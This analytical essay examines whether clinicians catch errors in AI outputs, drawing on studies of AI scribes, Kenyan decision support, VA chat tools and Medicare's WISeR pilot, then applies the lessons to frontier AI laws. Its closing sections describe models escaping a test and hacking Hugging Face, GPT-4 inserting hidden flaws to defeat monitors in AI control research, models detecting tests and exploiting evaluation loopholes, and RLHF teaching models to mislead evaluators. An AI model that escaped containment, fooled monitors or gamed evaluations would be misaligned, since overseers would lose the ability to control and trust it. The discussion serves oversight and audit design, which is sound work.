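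Those logs record whether a clinician started from the draft or from scratch, but not why. A clinician who starts from scratch may have spotted a dangerous mistake in the draft, disliked its tone or never read it. It is also unclear why the Kenyan officers who did not act on harmful advice ignored it.

*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a larger project at Dartmouth, in which a tool compares AI drafts with the replies doctors sent, using 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers tested six models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. This method can show which models write drafts that need more work, at a scale no panel of reviewers could match, but clinicians didn't review the drafts, so the project didn't test whether they would catch errors.

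### Decision support in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested its AI tool more thoroughly than most hospitals have tested theirs. The 42% catch rate in the first section came from an early version, in which officers pressed a button to ask for advice. Penda then rebuilt the tool, called AI Consult, to run in the background. As an officer fills in the record, GPT-4o reviews each part of the visit and returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is an optional warning, and red opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

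This reverses the arrangement assumed in the rules, because the officer decides first and the model then checks the decision for mistakes. If the officer ignores an alert, the patient receives the same care they would have received without the model. When a physician overlooks an error in a scribe's draft, however, the model has added a new error to the record.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly given AI Consult to about half of its officers. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which officers had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are approximations calculated from the published reductions.

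| Part of the visit | Relative reduction in errors | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 28% | 19% |
| Tests | 10% | 35% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 35% | 29% |
| Treatment | 13% | 57% | 49% |

These are substantial gains for a tool in real use. However, the raters, who applied a fairly demanding standard, still found a treatment error in about half of the visits with the tool. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately on whether it contained an error. OpenAI, whose model was being tested, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

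The model also missed errors. Raters found an error in 33.6% of the treatments it finally marked green and 20.5% of the diagnoses it finally marked green. An officer who took a green tick as approval would have missed those errors too, which is an example of automation bias.

The study's most useful evidence on explanations comes from a nearly incidental measure, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first weeks, this share was 35–40% among officers who could see the alerts and about the same among those for whom the software recorded alerts without showing them. The alerts came with reasons from the start, but officers who saw those alerts were mostly not acting on them. Penda then made the software faster, had respected colleagues explain the tool, coached officers individually and showed each one how their rate compared with their peers'. The share fell to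 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

Some of the early failure was technical. Responses were slow, and red alerts did not always appear. It is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from coaching. But a written rationale was clearly not enough, and what seems to have helped was a manager who measured whether anyone responded.

Responding took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report, describes a visit in which responding helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The alert's explanation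 was about as useful as an explanation can be, because it gave her a fact she could verify with a stethoscope in under a minute.

### Whether Kenyan patients did better

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a formal trial of the same tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without it, so each officer's patients were all in the same group (a cluster-randomised design). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and counted treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days.

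Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit to patients, and although a small benefit remains possible, a large one is unlikely. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because treatment failures are rare in primary care.

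Experts who reviewed records of 2,000 visits were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the tool. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in the earlier study may have been due to its more intensive rollout. The trial added no incentives to use the tool.

The experts also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officer's response justified in 284 cases.

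Only 195 officers followed the advice fully, so at least 521 of the 716 unjustified responses came from officers who set some or all of it aside. Most of the advice was good, and the officers' main failing was relying on it too little. The totals combine good and bad alerts, so they do not show how often officers caught the 42 bad ones.

This finding points to the same weakness as the errors in scribes' notes, though it would reassure a regulator who worried only about over-reliance. Officers could not reliably tell when to follow the model, even though each alert came with a reason.

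### The Veterans Affairs inspector general's review

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs a national system of hospitals and clinics, gives staff two general chat tools, VA GPT and Microsoft's Copilot Chat, that they may use with patients' information. The VA Office of Inspector General warned of a safety risk in a short memorandum in January 2026, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, and published the full review in June.

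Nobody at the VA could tell the inspectors how widely staff used the tools for patient care. The inspectors instead looked at 135 prompts that staff had shared with one another. They judged 79 to be clinical, including 56 for writing notes and 17 for summarising. The VA did not test these prompts or the text they produced.

The VA had done much more for its pilot AI scribe, which it classified as "high-impact". Under federal policy, that classification required testing before use, continuing monitoring and human oversight. The VA did not classify its chat tools as high-impact, although they did much the same job. Its leaders compared them to search engines and stressed that users were responsible for the results. The VA Office of Inspector General rejected the comparison because a chat tool composes new text. A search engine also takes clinicians to the source, which they can check.

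The inspectors searched the VA's system for reporting medical errors and near misses, which receives about 180,000 reports a year, and found no mention of AI. They did not measure an error rate, and the absence of reports mentioning AI is weak evidence that the tools caused no problems. The reporting form had no category for AI, the VA could not identify which records staff had written with it, and a safety manager might file a case under what happened to the patient without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

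The VA's safety centre asked for an AI category in 2025 but got no decision. After the January memorandum, it planned to add one. The department accepted the recommendations, one only in principle, and set a target of April 2027 to finish the work. Until staff can label AI-written records, a clinician who finds an error will usually correct it for only one patient, and the people who maintain the prompts won't hear about it.

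### What the audits do not record

Very few audits can say what happened to a wrong output.

| Tool | Wrong outputs | Who identified them | Share clinicians corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe in California | 5.3% of drafts had a serious error | The physicians whose notes they were | Not measured |
| Chart summaries in San Diego | 46 comments about missing information on 208 summaries | The physicians using them | Not measured |
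| Drafted replies (simulation) | 4 of 18 | The researchers, who planted them | About a third |
| Advice on request in Kenya | 115 of 1,469 visits | A panel of physicians | 42%, at most |
| Chat tools at the VA | Unknown | Nobody | Unknown |

In both rows with a catch rate, someone other than the treating clinician decided which outputs were wrong. Otherwise, errors the clinician misses would not appear in the data, and less careful checking would make the tool look better.

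Even those two studies do not show whether an explanation helped. To show that, a study would have to record whether clinicians opened the explanation for a wrong output and then changed the output. A PubMed search found no deployment studies that logged whether clinicians opened citations, although one may exist elsewhere. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* notes that earlier evaluations of AI scribes relied largely on surveys and interviews, and that little research had compared real drafts with the notes clinicians signed.

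The missing data would not be hard to collect. Record software in the New York study already logged what clinicians did with a draft, and logging a click on a citation is no harder than logging a click on a reply button. Penda came closest to collecting it, because its system could link an alert to a later change in the record. But officers had to acknowledge a red alert to continue, so an acknowledgement does not show that they read the reason.

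At first, Penda did not log even the acknowledgements. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult issued several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not determine whether the officer had seen the alerts.

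## Why review becomes a formality and what catches errors better

Most AI drafts are correct, so a clinician who checks one carefully usually finds no errors and finishes work later. Over months, sensible people learn to stop checking. Requiring an explanation with each output helps only if it makes checking easier or more rewarding.

### The cost of checking

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat checking as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. People verify an answer when that takes clearly less effort than working it out themselves, and otherwise tend to accept it. In the experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made little difference to over-reliance on easy mazes but reduced it on hard ones,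 where following an explanation was much quicker than solving the maze. The difficulty of the explanation and the reward for a right answer also affected over-reliance.

In a hypothetical example, a physician signs 20 AI-drafted notes a day, and one contains a serious error.

| What the physician does | Minutes per note | Minutes per day | Serious AI errors caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the note without AI | 6 | 120 | |
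| Skims the draft and signs | 0.5 | 10 | 0 |
| Reads the draft against memory | 2 | 40 | 0.5 |
| Checks every statement against the transcript | 7 | 140 | 0.9 |

Checking every statement takes longer than writing the notes by hand, so hardly anyone would keep it up. Reading the notes against memory takes 30 minutes a day more than skimming and catches an error every second day, or one error per extra hour. That hour could be well worth it for patients, but it is the physician's time, which the hospital bought the scribe to save.

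Suppose the vendor then improves the model until only one note in 200 has a serious error. A physician who still spends half an hour a day reading notes now catches one error every 20 days, or one for every ten hours of reading. Patients are much safer, and the physician has even less reason to read the notes.

An explanation can change this calculation by making the check faster. If each statement linked to the right moment in the transcript, a full check might take three minutes instead of seven. The physician would then spend 50 minutes a day more than skimming takes and catch 0.9 errors, or about 56 minutes per error. A rationale that makes the draft more convincing but no quicker to verify has the opposite effect, because it makes skimming feel safer.

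### Rare errors and signatures

People also get worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects, a task similar to baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped mammograms with known results into the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a set where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. These percentages won't carry over exactly to reading notes, which is a different task from searching images,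 but a model that errs in one note out of 200 creates the same kind of problem.

Airports deal with it by projecting fictional weapons onto X-rays of real bags. Screeners get practice, and their employer gets a catch rate. A hospital could plant errors in AI drafts in the same way, provided that its physicians knew about the practice and its software removed every planted error before the note entered the record. (The second condition would make most hospital lawyers nervous, with some reason.)

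Liability gives clinicians little incentive in practice to check notes, even though whoever signs a note is generally responsible for its contents. Few errors injure anyone and fewer lead to a lawsuit, while checking takes time every day. The signature also shifts risk away from the vendor and the hospital, which could fix a fault for every patient at once. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they barely control. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs put their staff in roughly that position when they stressed that users were responsible for whatever the chat tools produced.

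Moving all the liability to vendors would give physicians even less reason to read the notes they sign. Sharing it would give both vendors and physicians a reason to catch errors, but courts would then have to decide how much checking is reasonable for a physician with 20 notes to sign.

### Whether human oversight can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks that oversight rules can do harm as well as fail. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot do the supervising they require. An agency can then use the human supervisor to justify a flawed system, and blame that person when the system fails. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review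 before adopting the algorithm.

WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI in advance approvals, resembles the cases Green worries about. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the pilot, presents review by licensed clinicians as a safeguard against wrongful refusals. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) sets this beside the Electronic Frontier Foundation's (EFF) doubts about whether those clinicians have enough time and authority to override the software. Until someone resolves those doubts, the promise of clinician review reassures the public with little evidence behind it.

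Green is probably too pessimistic about what people can do in some medical tasks. For example, human checking removed most of the significant errors from speech recognition notes. But his proposal still holds, because a hospital whose reviewers do catch errors could present the evidence.

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that a person in an automated process can have jobs other than correcting it, such as slowing it down, treating the people it affects with dignity, or being accountable for the result. A reviewer could do all of this without catching any errors. These are fair reasons to keep a human involved, but a hospital that relies on them should not also count the reviewer as protection against mistakes.

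The most practical objection is that keeping a useful tool out of clinics while someone gathers evidence on oversight also harms patients. Clinicians without AI make many errors too, as the Kenyan study of AI Consult found. A small trial with known errors before full adoption would meet most of Green's demand with a tolerable delay.

### Explanation or validation

Others doubt that medicine should require explanations at all. The best-known case against them is *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam. They discuss at length X-rays highlighted to show which areas influenced a model. A highlight does not show whether the model responded to a patch of infection, the border of the heart or a texture that no human would notice. The radiologist assumes it was whatever seems medically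 sensible, and so concludes that the model is sensible. Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on rigorous validation across varied groups of patients, and would keep explanations mainly for developers and auditors looking for faults.

Doctors already prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work. As the philosopher Alex John London pointed out in 2019, they prescribed aspirin for most of a century without understanding its mechanism, because they had good evidence that it worked.

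Defenders of explanation mostly argue for it on grounds other than catching errors. In *Explainability for Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2020), Julia Amann and colleagues connected it to informed consent and legal responsibility. Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in the same year that patients must be able to contest an AI diagnosis, and that to do so they need to know what data the system used, how it might be biased, how well it performs, and how the doctor and the software divided the work. On this view, a patient deserves to know why an algorithm gave them low priority, even if explanations never help clinicians catch errors.

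These are good arguments, but they don't support every kind of explanation. To consent, a patient needs to know that the hospital uses AI and how often it is wrong, and only validation can establish the error rate. To hold someone accountable after an injury, investigators need a record of the input, the output, the model version and what the clinician did. Contesting a decision does require reasons, but they must be the ones that produced the decision. If a patient's race led a model to rate the patient as likely to become belligerent, the rationale might cite stress and medication instead, and the patient would waste the appeal disputing those.

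Validation also has weaknesses. It produces averages, while a physician has to decide about one patient. It goes out of date when the vendor replaces the model. It also takes more work for a language model than for a risk score, because someone has to judge free text instead of comparing a number with an outcome. Ghassemi and colleagues wrote before large language models reached clinics. A cited passage is easier to check than a heat map, so sources that readers can open are still worth having alongside validation results.

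### Four alternatives

Several approaches depend less on a clinician reading an explanation.

| Approach | How it could catch errors | Best available measurement |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician commits to a judgement first | The AI cannot shape the clinician's first view | Scores of 82%, against 85% when the AI went first and 75% without AI |
| The model abstains when it might be wrong | Nobody sees the wrong advice | Accuracy of 55%, against 50% with wrong advice and 62% without AI |
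| Software checks each statement against the chart | The clinician reads only the doubtful statements | 92.7% agreement with clinicians' consensus |
| The hospital tests locally and logs reversals | Repeated faults become visible across many cases | Reversal rates, but no catch rate |

The measurements are not comparable. Only the abstention study compared clinicians' decisions with and without advice that the researchers knew to be wrong.

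### Committing to a judgement first

A physician who has already written down a diagnosis should be harder to sway. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a collaborator. One group gave its own diagnoses and next steps before seeing the AI's, and the other saw the AI's first. In both groups, the AI then listed where it and the physician agreed or disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

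The order made no significant difference to overall scores. The group that saw the AI first scored three points higher, but the trial could reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. That group did significantly better, by 8.9 points, on final diagnoses and next steps, the parts that affect a patient most directly.

This result is weaker evidence against the clinician-first approach than it looks. The AI scored 87% on its own, so physicians who deferred to it usually gained. Committing to an answer first is meant to help when the AI's advice is bad, and Everett and colleagues didn't plant errors to test that. Still, the trial provides no evidence that committing first helps in those cases.

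Recording the clinician's answer first makes over-reliance visible. After physicians in the clinician-first group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Nobody could have identified those 12 without a first answer on record. The CORA study also needed first answers to separate good reliance from bad.

The trial also uncovered a flaw in the design. In a sample of 58 cases, the researchers checked how often the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3% of cases when the AI went first and 48% when the physician did. The physician's answer seems to have influenced the model, so the second opinion was only partly independent. A developer could fix that by hiding the physician's answer until the model has finished its own.

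Penda Health's AI Consult uses the same order in real clinics, where it reduced errors but did not clearly improve patients' outcomes. The approach suits diagnosis and treatment but not chart summaries, because a physician who first had to form a view of the whole chart would no longer need the summary.

### Models that abstain

In selective prediction, a model withholds its prediction when it is likely to be wrong, so the clinician has nothing to over-rely on. Developers have usually tested this approach by assuming that clinicians then decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on 259 hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*.

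The cases were real patients with acute respiratory failure, the condition in the earlier experiment with X-ray highlights. Each could have any combination of the same three diagnoses. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and six with an AI model, which was not a language model. For three of those six, the model was likely to mislead them about at least one condition. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see either every prediction or a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the suspect ones.

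| Decisions where the model was likely to mislead | No AI | Prediction shown | Model abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Did not treat a condition the patient had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Abstention eliminated nearly all the extra unnecessary treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. Clinicians apparently took the model's silence as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had ticked a box acknowledging that the model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Or the conditions the model displayed may have come to mind more easily. Jabbour and colleagues warn that undertreatment may be the more harmful mistake in these patients.

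Experience with decision-support tools may help. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used one and by two points among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians. The recovery in accuracy from 50% to 55% is also uncertain, because the researchers tested each group against the no-AI baseline and not against each other.

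A real product would also do worse at choosing when to abstain. Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones for realism, whereas a language model has to estimate its own uncertainty. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described one method in *Nature* in 2024: ask the model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. This exposes answers that the model makes up afresh each time, but not errors that it repeats. If a summariser calls a patient's severe stenosis moderate on every run, the method will rate the statement as safe.

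### Software that checks the chart

Checking a summary against hundreds of pages is tedious for people but not for software. VeriFact, a system that Philip Chung and colleagues described in 2025, splits AI-written text into simple statements, searches the patient's record for relevant passages, and has a language model judge whether those passages support each statement. It agreed with a consensus of clinicians up to 92.7% of the time, while the highest agreement between individual clinicians was 88.5%.

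The important measures of checking software are how many wrong statements it flags and how many false alarms it raises. Agreement with clinicians doesn't measure either, because when nearly all statements are correct, even a checker that approved everything would agree with them most of the time.

At the 1.5% hallucination rate that Asgari and colleagues found, 15 of every 1,000 sentences would be wrong. If the checker flagged 80% of the wrong sentences and 5% of the correct ones (both rates are invented), it would raise 61 flags, 12 of them for real errors. A physician would then check 61 sentences instead of 1,000 and find an error in about one in five instead of one in 67. Having less to check and finding errors more often would ease both of the problems that turn review into a formality.

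The three unflagged errors would become harder to catch, because the physician would have even less reason to read those sentences. Penda had a similar problem, since raters found errors in a third of the treatments its tool marked green. If the same model writes and checks the summary, it may also repeat its misreading.

Omissions are a bigger gap, because a checker that works through a summary sentence by sentence cannot flag a missing drug allergy. A developer could instead have the software check whether each fact in the chart appears in the summary, but a chart contains thousands of facts and a good summary leaves most of them out. The software would have to judge which facts matter, and that is the task the model that wrote the summary got wrong.

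The approach is more promising for mistakes like the wrong stenosis grade in San Diego, because the right grade was in the chart. The next step is to measure whether physicians who see the flags correct more errors, because even a good checker helps only if someone acts on its warnings.

### Local testing and the WISeR records

Clinicians see one output at a time, whereas a hospital can look for patterns across thousands. Local testing in Michigan found a weakness in Epic's sepsis model that the vendor's figures had not indicated. With the federal model cards about to disappear, Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to record the alerts their staff override, the outputs they reverse and the time each review takes.

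WISeR shows what such records can reveal. Since January 2026, doctors in the pilot's six states have had to request approval for certain procedures, such as spinal injections for pain, if they want to be sure that Medicare will pay. Six private companies assess the requests with AI. EFF sued for information in March and published about 1,000 pages of CMS records in September. *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more in October.

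It is unclear whether WISeR uses language models. HIT Consultant describes Humata Health's tool in Oklahoma as matching clinical documents to Medicare's criteria, which either a language model or older software could do. EFF wrote in September that little was known about the vendors' systems. The companies' applications are now public and may settle the question, but until then WISeR is best treated as evidence about reviewing AI decisions in general.

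Its most quoted figures are the Texas approval rates, 62% before human review and 84% after it. Nonalgorithmic credits them to the October records, but they had already appeared in EFF's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026), which cites the *Washington Post* and was filed before CMS had released any records. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* adds that the physician review took place at Cohere Health, the company that runs the programme in Texas. Cohere's chief medical officer expected approval rates to improve as doctors became familiar with the paperwork, so some of the initial refusals may have resulted from missing documents rather than mistakes by the AI.

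Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show how often review catches errors. Nobody has published how many of the 16% of requests still unapproved after review should have been approved, or how many of the 62% approved initially should have been refused. CMS requires a clinician to review only refusals, so the process isn't designed to catch wrongful approvals.

The reviewers work for vendors that earn a share of what Medicare saves when it doesn't pay for a request, although the vendors lose that payment if the patient wins on appeal. According to EFF, a low quality score reduces a vendor's pay by only 5–10%. The Texas reviewers still reversed many refusals, but a hospital would be unwise to copy this payment arrangement.

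A log can also mislead when approvals are automatic. About a month before the launch, the Ohio vendor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. A perfect approval rate from that period would not be evidence of good AI or careful review.

The records were more useful for exposing operational faults. In *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, Hanson describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six vendors in the first three months. CMS told the New Jersey vendor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. The limit was three days. It questioned the Washington vendor about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". CMS found these problems through provider complaints and simple counts, and didn't need to understand how any model reached an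 answer. Hanson cautions that the letters don't show whether patients lost care they needed.

EFF also asked for any tests of the vendors' AI for accuracy, bias or hallucinations. Its list of the main documents released so far includes contracts, status reports and a guide to audits and quality scores, but no such tests.

A hospital that logs reversals would also need a second person to re-examine a random sample of outputs, without knowing what the first reviewer had done, to estimate the share of errors the first reviewer catches. If 5% of AI-drafted notes contain a serious error, a sample of 1,000 would include about 50, enough to estimate that share to within about 14 percentage points. At five minutes a note, the work would take 83 hours. Twenty physicians like the one in the invented example would save that much time in just over three days by checking their drafts against memory.

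## What the experience in medicine implies for rules on advanced AI

The most powerful general AI models now face rules that resemble those in medicine. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and six companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September 2026. The state laws concern catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These harms are far larger than a wrong grade for a heart valve, but preventing them takes similar steps. Someone must produce accurate information about the model, and a reader must notice a problem and be able to change what the company does.

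### What each rule requires

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must follow the framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and avoid materially false statements about their compliance. Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

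New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, copies most of this but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new state office that will receive the reports and can write further rules. Earlier drafts required an outside audit, but the final act does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

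Illinois SB 315 requires developers of advanced AI to undergo an audit every year from 2028. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

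*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of the White House accord. Each company should have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Newsday reports that President Trump has also signed an order letting the government vet advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release, again only if the developer agrees.

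| Rule | Link in the chain | Document or test | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and transparency reports (all three states) | Producing accurate information | Document | Yes, in California now |
| Incident reports (all three states) | Learning from failures | Document | Yes, in California now |
| Annual audit (Illinois) | Checking the developer's account | Test of compliance | From 2028 |
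| External auditor (White House accord) | Finding out whether controls catch problems | Test of a result | No |
| Board committee (White House accord) | Changing decisions | Neither | No |
| Federal vetting before release | Finding dangerous capabilities | Test of a result | No |

The binding duties mostly concern documents, and the rules that come closest to testing a result are voluntary. SB 53 is a partial exception, because a developer that promises a test in its framework must run it, but the developer decides what to promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concludes that companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. A law that holds companies to their own promises also gives them a reason to keep those promises vague, as the Pieces settlement did in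 Texas.

The Illinois audit mainly tests whether the developer follows the law. Under the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, the auditor must assess whether the developer has given senior staff the power to carry out its safety processes. This check is useful because a reviewer without authority cannot stop anything. However, the text does not require the auditor to test a model or count how many dangerous outputs the safeguards stop. A developer could therefore pass by following its framework, even if the framework's safeguards work poorly.

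The text is stronger on independence. It bars either side from having a financial interest in the other and prohibits tying the auditor's pay to the findings. Medicare's WISeR pilot has no such separation, since its reviewers work for vendors that earn a share of what Medicare saves.

What auditors will do under the accord is less clear. Mascellino writes that they will assess whether the companies' controls work, but according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), they will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. An auditor can test a control by staging a violation and seeing whether anyone notices. Establishing that a general model does what its designers intended is much harder, and the field has no agreed method for it.

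### An incident that the law missed

In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho (2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*) reports that California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the hack. OpenAI had once opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

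The law's definition of a critical safety incident may explain why. An event counts if someone is hurt, if harm follows from a catastrophic risk, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that injures nobody and costs far less than $1 billion usually meets none of these conditions. New York and Illinois use nearly the same definition, so their 72-hour deadline would not have helped.

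European law leaves a similar gap in hospitals, because a small error that a physician corrects is probably not a "serious incident". Near misses are the best source of early warnings because they are much more common than disasters. If a reporting rule leaves them out, regulators will learn very little from it until a disaster happens.

### Lessons that carry over

ONC ended its model card requirement partly because clinicians rarely opened the cards. Nobody had counted how often hospital committees opened them. Legislators can avoid a similar dispute over whether anyone uses the documents by naming a reader for each one and recording what that reader does with it. New York has at least created an office for this purpose. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports. Developers also send it summaries, usually every three months, of the risks of models they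 use internally, but SB 53 doesn't expressly require anyone to review the summaries.

Regulators should also plant errors and measure what share of them reviewers catch, because reviewers' confidence in a safeguard is a poor substitute for a test. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, most physicians considered the AI drafts safe after missing errors in them.

Researchers on AI control already run tests of this kind to see whether a developer's safeguards would hold even if a model were working against them. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to put hidden flaws into code, then measured how well a weaker model and a small amount of human review kept the flaws out. An auditor could plant similar failures in a company's real monitoring system, with precautions to keep them from causing harm.

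Even a test with 29 planted failures would be informative. If overseers caught all of them, an auditor could be 95% confident that they catch at least 90% of failures of that kind, because overseers with a lower catch rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). To show a catch rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, overseers would have to catch every one of about 300 planted failures. Neither result would provide much evidence about failures unlike the planted ones.

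Warnings help only if someone acts on them. At Penda Health, red alerts made little difference until managers improved the software and coached the officers. Frontier developers may have the same weakness. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had disregarded warnings from their own staff months before the company's models started to break into other organisations' systems. If that is right, people inside the company saw the danger but could not change the decision, and a better explanation of the model would not have enabled them to. A log of each warning, who dealt with it and what changed would at least show where warnings had been ignored. The new board committees could ask for such a log at their first meetings, which the companies aim to hold by 31 January.

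Rules on advanced AI should not let documentation replace testing. A local test of Epic's sepsis model revealed problems that the vendor's figures had not shown. A US model card could be complete without any results from outside testing. SB 53 has a similar weakness. It requires a transparency report to summarise the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but a developer that used none appears to be able to comply by saying so.

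### How far the analogy holds

Catch rates from medicine may overstate how often people would catch errors by advanced AI. A physician who doubts a summary can check the cardiology note, but someone overseeing an AI agent that has rewritten thousands of lines of code overnight has no check that simple, and the agent may be the better programmer. Tests with planted errors are also limited, because people can only plant flaws that somebody understands. Software can check some kinds of work, such as a formal mathematical proof, but not whether an agent's plan for a company's network is wise.

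The models may also behave differently. An AI scribe that wrongly records diabetes would presumably do so whether or not anyone was auditing it, but an auditor cannot assume this of stronger models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A hospital can reasonably treat a planted-error test as a fair sample of its reviewers' work, but a frontier developer would also need blind second reviews of what its models did in real use.

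Models can also learn to give answers that their assessors like. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues studied models trained with a common method that rewards answers people approve of. The training made the models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about long passages and 18.3% for programming problems.

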